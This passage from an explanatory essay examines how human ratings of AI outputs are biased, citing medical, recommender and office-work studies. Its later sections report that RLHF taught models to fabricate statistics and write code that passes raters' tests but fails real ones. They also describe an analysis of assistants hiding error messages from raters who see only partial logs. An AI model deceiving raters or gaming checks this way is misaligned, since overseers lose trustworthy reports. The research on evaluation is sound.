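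The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Nearly all the remaining failures still lacked a sign from the user, but that is to be expected because no user saw the new answers. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether today's users have become better at objecting.

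Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a user can run the code and see it break. Recipients' complaints are probably a reasonable guide to quality in that field, but a poor one where people can't check the answer themselves. Outside raters can catch some of the failures that recipients miss if the firm sends them a random sample of all conversations, including the great majority that nobody rated.

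### Medical consultations rated from both sides

Google's research on AMIE, a conversational system for medical consultations, has repeatedly collected ratings from both people in the patient's role and clinicians. The original study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), comes close to the two-by-two design. Twenty actors played patients in 149 scenarios. They went through each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a primary care doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each chat, the actor filled in a questionnaire. A specialist doctor later read and rated both consultations, partly on the same questions, such as how well the adviser had handled the patient's concerns.

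The two groups largely agreed. Patient actors rated AMIE significantly higher than they rated the doctors on 24 of 26 measures, and specialists did so on 28 of 32. The specialists could see the correct diagnosis, so their ratings are evidence against the worry that patients liked AMIE even though its medicine was bad. The specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in giving appropriate advice on escalation and follow-up, avoiding unsuitable treatment, or making things up, all of which patients would struggle to judge.

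Counting the measures on which each group preferred AMIE does not give an estimate of inflation, because the counts could be the same even if actors preferred it by a whole point and specialists by a third of a point. Estimating it requires each group's average on the questions that both answered.

The actors were also unusual recipients because they were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners who were not ill and knew the scenario before the chat began. They had no real worry for reassurance to relieve, and they were less likely to miss the flaws in a weak explanation. This put them somewhere between recipients and outside raters, so I would expect their ratings to resemble the specialists' even if AMIE could inflate the ratings of real patients. AMIE's replies were also longer and better organised than the doctors', which, according to the study, may have given an impression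 of greater effort. Both actors and specialists saw this difference, and an influence on both groups' ratings tends to cancel out when they are compared.

Some of AMIE's lead probably came from the use of text chat, since doctors rarely take a history by typing. In the later *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient-actors gave AMIE and the doctors nearly identical scores for politeness (0.89 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the same score for listening. AMIE still led in assessing the patient's condition, 0.91 to 0.81. The studies used different versions of AMIE, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even a well-designed rating of manner can partly measure how comfortable the person being rated is with typing.

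*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which used images as well as text, improved the outside ratings by having three specialists independently judge each of its 210 consultations. The original study had used only one specialist per consultation, so a gap between the patient's and specialist's ratings could have reflected that specialist's personal taste.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Boston clinic. One hundred patients chatted with it before an urgent care appointment. Patients rated the conversation on standard questionnaires, and three clinicians later rated the same conversation on criteria from the same sources. About 91% of the 98 patients in the analysis completed the survey after the chat, so the ratings are much less self-selected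 than thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, although the patients had volunteered for a study of AI.

Here the clinicians tended to give the higher ratings. Taken at face value, the gap would mean that patients' ratings were deflated, which isn't a sensible conclusion. Clinicians may have been comparing AMIE with trainees, and patients comparing it with their own doctor. The study has no randomised comparison that could remove such differences. The researchers switched AMIE to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations, but they did not assign patients to the two versions at random, and no human doctor did the same job. Just before filling in the questionnaire, patients had also spoken to a supervising doctor, who had been told to clear up any errors in the chat. Few people who use an assistant at home get such help before they rate it.

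### How reliable outside raters are

All of these comparisons treat the outside rating as the steadier one. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, tested whether outside ratings are reliable. They recruited 124 crowd workers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers rated each conversation on 18 qualities, from accuracy to rapport, while imagining themselves as the person seeking a film. Removing seven careless workers left 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per conversation.

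They measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations, as opposed to differences between raters and random noise:

reliability = V(conversation) / [V(conversation) + (V(rater) + V(noise)) / k]

V is variance, and k is the number of raters whose scores the researcher averages. A value of 1 would mean that ratings depend only on the conversation.

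| Quality | One rater | Average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Müller and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. By their formula, reaching 0.75 would take about seven raters for accuracy and about 22 for humanness. Flattery is also most likely to affect social qualities. If outside raters report no difference in rapport between a plain and a flattering version, they may just have been unable to perceive one from a transcript. In the two-by-two example, their 3.6 rating for both versions would then be weak evidence that the flattery gave recipients nothing of value.

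Raters also differed considerably in how strict they were. A firm should therefore have the same outside raters judge both versions, or assign raters to versions at random. Otherwise, a few strict raters assigned to one version could create a spurious difference in differences.

Ratings of many of the 18 qualities rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the service were closely linked, as were accuracy, usefulness and ease of use. Müller and colleagues call this a *halo effect*, in which raters form one overall impression that influences their answers to every question. Giving outsiders a longer questionnaire may therefore not separate competence from charm. Some of the correlation could be genuine, though, because more accurate conversations may also be more useful and satisfying. The study covers only film recommendations between people and does not include the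 original film-seekers' own opinions, so it measures how far outsiders agree with one another but not how well they understand the recipient.

In *Standing in Your Shoes*, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared users' actual preferences in a recommender system with other people's estimates of those preferences, and found the estimates fairly accurate. Outsiders can apparently judge a user's taste fairly well, at least when they have some information about the user.

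But guessing what a recipient likes is the wrong task for detecting inflated ratings. An outside rater who correctly predicts that the tenant will be delighted with a confident wrong answer reproduces her inflated rating. Instructions to adopt the user's perspective, like those in the film study, encourage this. It would be better to tell the rater the tenant's circumstances and ask whether the answer solves her problem, regardless of whether it would please her.

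## Hiding the source of an output from its rater

An outside rater who knows the tenant's circumstances may also know which company's assistant answered her, or that a rival answer came from a human adviser. Either fact can affect the score before the rater reads the answer. Blinding withholds such facts from the rater. It is easier than hiring an expert or waiting for the outcome, but deleting a logo is not enough.

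### A blinded rating, step by step

Suppose a firm wants to know whether its assistant answers tenants' questions as well as housing advisers do. It collects 100 questions, gets one answer to each from the assistant and one from an adviser, and recruits outside raters who know housing law. It then takes six steps:

1. Remove names, logos, revealing file names and phrases such as "as an AI".
2. Match the formats. If the assistant writes in bullet points and the advisers write plain emails, the layout gives the source away.
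3. Randomise the order, so that the assistant's answer comes first about half the time. Otherwise a habit of preferring the first answer would favour one side.
4. Hide the hypothesis and the tenant's reaction. Raters learn that they are judging housing advice, but not which answer the firm hopes will win or whether the tenant was grateful.
5. Collect the ratings and lock them.
6. Ask each rater to guess which answer came from the assistant, and why.

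*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares AI systems' work with that of human experts. The researchers' first three steps for an AI judge were to mask who produced each piece of work, put both pieces through the same program to extract their content and appearance, and balance their positions.

The guesses in the last step test whether the blinding held. Raters with no clue would be right about 50 times in 100, so 70 correct guesses would be hard to put down to luck. But if the assistant's answers were better and the raters expected them to be, they could have identified the source from the quality alone, without any leak of style. A reason like "it used the same stock phrases every time" suggests a leak, while "it got the notice period right" probably doesn't. Discarding everyone who guessed correctly would be a mistake, since they may include the best judges of quality. A result near 50 isn't conclusive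 either, because raters can hold confident beliefs that are wrong half the time.

In a more direct test, the firm shows the same answer to randomly chosen groups of raters, telling one group that it came from an AI and another that it came from a person.

### What people expect of a model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran an experiment of this kind with recipients. They assigned each of 162 people to one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family, ranging from weak to strong within each family. Before starting, each participant saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page sometimes described a different model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

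Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. Both before and after the session, they gave the model one rating for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence.

| Landing page | Models that participants actually used | Usefulness and ease before use (1–5) | Intelligence before use (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | Two-thirds weakest, one-third middle | 4.21 | 5.46 |
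| Matched | Equal thirds | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | One-third middle, two-thirds strongest | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The first ratings could only reflect the page, since nobody had used the model yet. After three tasks, ratings had fallen in the overstated group and risen in the understated group. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed without closing, although their main text gives a significance test only for the gap before use. They also found that ratings moved more after use when the page had misdescribed the model more, which is evidence that the gap shrank but doesn't show that any of it lasted.

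People in the overstated group were using worse models on average, because a strongest-tier model can't be oversold and a weakest-tier one can't be undersold. If they still gave the higher ratings at the end, the landing page had affected ratings more than the real difference between the models did.

GPT-5 graded what participants produced. The grades rose with the true strength of the model (a standardised effect of 0.44 per tier) and did not differ significantly by landing page (0.14, p = 0.28), though the page could still have a small effect on quality. The grades a participant's work received did not predict how their opinion of the model changed, but whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had grown more confident in working with it did. This evidence about opinions is weaker, because GPT-5's grades correlated with human raters' at only about 0.3 (the human raters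 agreed with each other no better), and noise of that size can hide a link between a person's work and their opinion. A rating of "met my expectations" is also similar to the opinion it predicts.

The landing page changed behaviour as well. On the acronym task, people in the overstated group sent more and shorter messages, mostly instructions, while those in the understated group wrote longer ones and worked more collaboratively. So a name the recipient sees can affect the conversation itself, and hiding it later from an outside rater won't undo that. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity from users who rate it, as some public leaderboards do, or measuring their expectations beforehand and adjusting for them.

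### AI and human labels

A label can also lower an AI system's score. In the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated identical advice higher when it was labelled as coming from a person. Morabito and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which people marked down content labelled as AI regardless of its quality. Raters who know the source may therefore underrate an assistant compared with a human adviser. When they compare two assistants, they may favour the more famous one.

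Whether a label's effect is an error depends on who is rating and what the rating is for. A layperson who cannot check medical advice has good reason to consider where it came from, just as she would trust a pharmacist over a stranger. An expert who can check the advice has much less use for the label. Emotional support is a harder case because part of the comfort in a kind message may be knowing that somebody took the trouble to write it. A blinded rating measures how good the words are. It does not measure how supported people will feel by a product that openly tells them it is an AI, which may be what a firm wants to know.

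### The recipient's reaction

Conversations have a further source of bias that essays and spreadsheets lack, because the recipient's next message often shows what they thought of the answer. A rater who reads "thank you, that's such a relief" knows the recipient's opinion before rating the answer.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) measured how seeing the user's follow-up message affected raters' scores. They took 100 exchanges from conversations about which film to watch and had 84 crowd workers score the recommendations from 0 to 100 on four qualities. Some workers saw only the request and the reply, while others also saw the follow-up. Two experts separately rated how satisfied the user was.

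| Quality | Median score, reaction hidden | Median score, reaction shown | Correlation with experts, hidden | Correlation with experts, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 | 65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Explanation quality | 25 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Average relevance scores barely changed when workers could see the user's reaction, because two opposite errors offset each other. Workers often gave high scores to recommendations that did not fit the request if the user had accepted them, and low scores to fitting ones that the user disliked. These were errors because relevance should depend only on the request and the reply. Workers also agreed less about relevance when they could see the reaction.

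The follow-up message seems to have helped workers rate usefulness. A user who replies "I've already seen that" supplies a fact no outsider could have guessed, and the workers' scores moved closer to the experts'. But the researchers had told workers to rely on the message when judging usefulness, so some of the shift came from following that instruction. The experts were also rating satisfaction. Scores that track satisfaction more closely are an improvement for film recommendations, where the main aim is to please the user, but a poor sign for legal advice.

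Follow-up messages thus mix information with approval. Siro and colleagues found them most helpful when the request was vague, complicated or about something the worker didn't know. A firm could have someone extract the new facts ("she has already written to the landlord twice") and leave out the thanks. It could also have raters score each answer both before and after they see the next message. The second score may be better informed, and the difference shows how much the user's reaction changed the rating. If raters read the whole conversation before scoring it, the firm has no score from before they saw the reaction.

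### What medical trials show about blinded assessors

Medical researchers have studied the effect of hiding the source for longer. In many clinical trials, an *outcome assessor* judges how well patients have done, and they have asked whether assessors who know which treatment a patient received give different verdicts from those who don't. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) describes the findings so far as inconsistent. Much of the disagreement is between two kinds of study.

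Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same patients. This resembles the label test above, since only the assessor's knowledge differs. They found clear exaggeration for outcomes that require judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial design, gives the size for yes-or-no outcomes as a *ratio of odds ratios* of 0.64:

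ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessment / odds ratio from blinded assessment

An odds ratio below 1 means that treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, then a ratio of 0.64 between unblinded and blinded results implies that unblinded assessors would find about 0.51, which looks like a halving of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.64 is wide, from 0.43 to 0.96. For outcomes on a scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews found exaggeration of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

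The other approach compares trials that blinded their assessors with similar trials that did not. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four such analyses and found a ratio of 1.01, or no average difference. The MetaBLIND study of 2020 also found little difference on average. A later analysis of 858 trials, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, found a ratio of 1.00 for side effects. But *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* found larger effects in dental trials that had not blinded both patients and assessors, though we can't tell from it which of the two mattered.

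These results can all be correct. Trials differ in size, patients and general care as well as in blinding, and these differences can hide a bias or look like one. Assessors may also favour the new treatment in some trials and doubt it in others, so the average bias can be near zero even though many individual trials are wrong. Poor reporting makes the comparison less clear too. The pooled analyses counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded, and a trial's claim of blinding may be weak evidence that it took place. In *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings said the assessors were blinded, but five did not say how.

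The 0.64 from the comparison within trials may overstate the bias in trials generally, because researchers rarely pay for two assessors and probably do so where they already suspect that judgement will be swayed. The type of outcome doesn't seem to explain the rest of the difference. Assessors' hopes should sway subjective outcomes more than objective ones such as death, but in the study of side effects the ratio was close to 1 for subjective outcomes as well.

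The comparison within trials is the closer match for ratings of AI help, because the score is a judgement and a firm wants to know how its own raters would score the same output if they knew its source. How much their scores would change probably depends on what they hope to see. An employee rating the company's new model is more like an assessor on a trial team than a crowd worker is.

Knowing the treatment seems to bias patients' reports more than assessors'. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for assessors. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* also concludes that unblinded assessors cause less bias than unblinded patients. Some of the patients' extra benefit may be real, since people who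 expect to feel better sometimes do. Even so, these findings support using blinded outside raters when recipients can't help knowing which product they used.

### Expert comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of paid office work across 44 occupations, used blinding to compare AI models with professionals. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, which included legal documents, financial spreadsheets and engineering designs. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by a professional and some by a model. Comparisons took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which made nine comparisons per task for each model.

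The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI ran the test, so it is mildly reassuring that a competitor's model got the top score.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the professional. They calculated the agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, and it averaged 71%. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. Experts in the same occupation, with an hour to spend, evidently have different ideas of good work, and blinding does not remove that disagreement.

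Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was incomplete. They removed model names from file names but did not change style or content. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, and they suggest this was partly because experts could more easily tell those models' work from a human's. Experts who recognised the AI's work could have marked it down if they disliked AI or up if they liked it, so the direction of any bias in the 47.6% is unknown. Asking the experts to guess the source would have helped show how often they could recognise it.

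Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Stripping the formatting to make the outputs match more closely would have hidden part of the quality that the experts were there to judge, because a client who orders a slide deck cares how it looks. A firm can reduce this problem by asking for two ratings, one of the bare content and one of the finished product. The second will be less well blinded, but it can be compared with the first.

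### Physician review at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) used more thorough blinding in a study of live medical care at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. It tested AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians are the recipients of the AI's help, and patients bear the consequences.

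A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, with a 1 or 2 indicating a clinically meaningful error. For about a quarter of the records, two physicians gave independent ratings. The physicians on the panel did not know what the study was about, that the tool existed or which clinicians had it. They also had little AI style to recognise, since clinicians wrote the records in both groups.

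| Aspect of care | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Two physicians within one point | Agreement on whether there was an error (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 78% | 0.26 |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 66% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 69% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 13% | 67% | 0.22 |

The statistic κ (kappa) is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, so these values are low, though Korom and colleagues call them fair. Low agreement does less damage in a blinded study than in an unblinded one. A physician who doesn't know which group they are rating may be too strict or too lenient, but has no reason to favor one group. Such mistakes mostly add noise, which makes a real difference harder to detect without creating a false one.

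Blinding could not remove the tool's influence on the records. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. A physician reading a fuller note may conclude that the clinician asked more questions, when the clinician may only have written more of them down. The largest improvement was in history-taking, which is consistent with this concern because a reader can judge history-taking only from the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings of the records on the same form showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the figure may be larger because a language model had already been assessing the same notes during the visit.

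The same limit applies to the tenant's answer, because a rater who can't see the brand still sees the answer's two confident reasons. In Wen and colleagues' study, training the model made evaluators easier to mislead even though they were blinded.

Clinicians who used the tool liked it, but it made no statistically significant difference to whether patients said they felt better. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, although they rated only one in eight, and all 36 who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave. In a phone call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

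One result from those calls shows why patients' behaviour can't replace the physicians' ratings. Patients who had received medicine that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think that patients were responding to whether they felt their need for medicine had been met. The comparison suggests that a patient's satisfaction is weak evidence that the prescription was correct, though they ran it after seeing the data, and the two groups may have had different illnesses.

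*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda, which enrolled 9,691 patients and tracked their outcomes. Expert reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that they rated a diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 70% higher for these clinicians. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The reviewers may still have been right about the records, because treatment failed for so few patients in either group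 that better decisions could have prevented only a few failures within two weeks.

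## How outside human raters can still be misled

Blinding stops raters from being influenced by the name on an answer, but they still have to decide whether the answer is right. A model trained on their judgements may produce more of the errors they miss. Wen and colleagues tested this under conditions that in some ways favoured the raters. The raters had received no help from the model, did not know which version of it had written each output, and earned more for correct judgements.

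### Training a model on what raters approve

RLHF directly raises only the *training reward*, an automatic stand-in for human judgement, so Wen and colleagues measured how it affected raters' actual judgements and true correctness.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a program. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

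The reading task used two training rewards. The *general* reward came from a reward model trained on ChatbotArena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to their own requests. The *task-specific* reward came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments like those in the experiment. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, raters had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. This crude reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

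Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each, with the passage on the screen. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired extra people and dropped the weakest after a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. A correct judgement of a reading answer earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, a confident correct judgement earned $9 and a confident wrong one $1.

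| Setup | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any setup, so nearly all of the extra approval was score inflation. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than chance. Their overall approval rose by only 6 points, while their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points. The 24-point figure covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that raters became worse at telling right answers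 from wrong ones, rejecting more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's work.

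The raters' written explanations show why they accepted wrong answers. Before RLHF, the reading model often invented evidence that had little to do with its answer, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for one option, its invented evidence looked relevant, and its logical errors were subtler. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. One rater accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.

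RLHF changed the model's wrong programs in a similar way. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all of a rater's tests and still fail most of the benchmark's. One program passed four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, and the rater was certain it was correct. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests.

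To find out whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained further models with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge their outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the other rewards. This is good evidence that the harm came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But human approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a firm that picked its model by approval might have rejected the more accurate one. The reward did not depend on how well the reading model explained its answers, so its explanations were unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure".

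The size of these effects probably depends on the setting. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Most people need around a quarter of an hour to read that much, so raters with three minutes could only skim. The programming reward was also modeled on how the raters checked programs, which makes it less surprising that the trained model's programs passed their checks. But much real feedback comes from less careful people. Wen and colleagues point out that public ratings often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on each.

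The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, far smaller than the models used in current assistants, so the figures are not estimates for today's products. A stronger model makes fewer errors on questions like these, so raters have fewer to miss. But the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot, and a stronger model can produce more convincing arguments for them.

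### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in that experiment could see the whole output, but an assistant that operates a computer may do much of its work out of the rater's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF favours in that situation. In its mathematical model, the rater sees partial records, forms beliefs about what happened, and prefers the record with the higher expected value under those beliefs. The paper's examples involve installing software, and the invented numbers here follow the same pattern.

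Suppose an assistant is asked to install a program, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points to the user, skipping the job is worth 0, and a failed installation is worth −3. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5. The rater sees only a log. Success always prints a message, but an empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the job or hid a failure. When the log is empty, the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, and so values the outcome at 0.2 × −5 = −1.

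In another task, the installation always works but prints nothing by default. A rater who sees an empty log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have done the job or skipped it, and so values the log at 3. The assistant can instead print a long log that proves the program works, but the user loses 1 point by having to read it.

| Assistant's choice | Real value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
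| Risky installation, errors shown | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Risky installation, errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Reliable installation, no log | 6 | 3 |
| Reliable installation, long log | 5 | 5 |

In both tasks, training on the rater's preferences favours the worse choice. Hiding errors is an example of *deceptive inflation*. It makes raters overestimate the result by more, on average, than the best available behaviour would, and it earns a higher rating. Printing the long log is an example of *overjustification*. It makes raters underestimate the result by less, but the result itself is worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

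They prove that at least one of these effects must occur whenever training finds the highest-rated behaviour and that behaviour is not really the best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record, and that the really best behaviour does not share the top rating. The main step is short. For any behaviour, averaged over its results,

score − quality = overestimation − underestimation

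The highest-rated behaviour has a higher score and lower quality than the best behaviour. Score minus quality is therefore larger for the highest-rated behaviour, so its overestimation must be higher, its underestimation lower, or both.

A firm that tells its raters to distrust empty logs would discourage hidden failures but encourage padded logs. In the risky task, hiding errors remains worthwhile unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 60%. In the reliable task, a long log remains worthwhile unless the rater is more than 83% sure that an empty log means success.

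Lang and colleagues also tried a learning method that accounts for what the rater can see and believe. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose badly, the method found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method needs an exact description of the rater's beliefs, which no firm has. Even with that description, ratings may not reveal everything the rater cares about. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the rater's choices can't show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

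### Confident and agreeable wording

An answer can mislead raters through its tone alone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative when writing article summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers, who were told to search the web to check facts, marked each output for several kinds of error. The researchers also checked a sample of the outputs themselves.

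| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the outputs in the reverse order from the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. Part of the real difference in errors may come from length, since the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

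The researchers' ranking is less certain than the finding that raters missed errors. The researchers sampled 300 outputs, or about 60 for each of five instructions (two others varied how complex the language was), so 20.3% and 24.6% may differ by only two or three outputs. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. The crowd's figures may be too low because Hosking and colleagues combined several workers' answers by majority, so an error that only one careful worker noticed would usually go uncounted.

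Asking raters about specific errors did not fully separate their judgments of accuracy from their general impressions. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that answered a different request. These outputs were irrelevant but no less accurate than usual. Crowd workers still marked them as less factual, apparently because they had already decided that the outputs were bad.

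Outside raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using requests in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access compared a convincing answer that agreed with the user and a truthful one that explained the mistake, with five workers judging each pair. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false.

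The test was demanding because the researchers had instructed a model to write the agreeable answers and selected the best of 4,096 attempts at each. Ordinary answers should be less persuasive, but the test still shows the limits of relying on an outsider's lack of personal interest.

It is less clear how often ordinary ratings reward agreement. In 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also favoured truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this finding by checking whether the user's claim was valid. Across three collections of human preferences, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. In one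 of the three, ChatbotArena, the raters are also recipients, because they judge answers to their own requests. Human ratings evidently do not reward flattery everywhere, though they may still do so on particular subjects or claims.

### Persuasion by newer models

The experiments on RLHF and wording used models from 2023 and 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran nearly 19,000 text conversations, many of them with current or recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. Elite competitive debaters moved the average rating 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

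The number of claims seemed to affect opinions more than their accuracy did. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), which suggests that they were largely unable to notice falsehoods.

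These participants were the targets of persuasion, not outside raters, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade them. Policy proposals have no correct answer, so the study can't provide a false positive rate. It still weakens the hope that people will see through a newer model's bad arguments without help.

It also suggests a simple measure that firms could test on their raters, a cap on the length of the argument that accompanies an answer. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words at human typing speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points out of 100. A cap might give raters fewer false claims to check, but it could also remove the evidence they need to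 recognise a correct answer.

### Aids for human raters

More time, more expertise and access to sources are the obvious remedies. The evidence for each is indirect, because none of the experiments above compared raters who had it with similar raters who lacked it.

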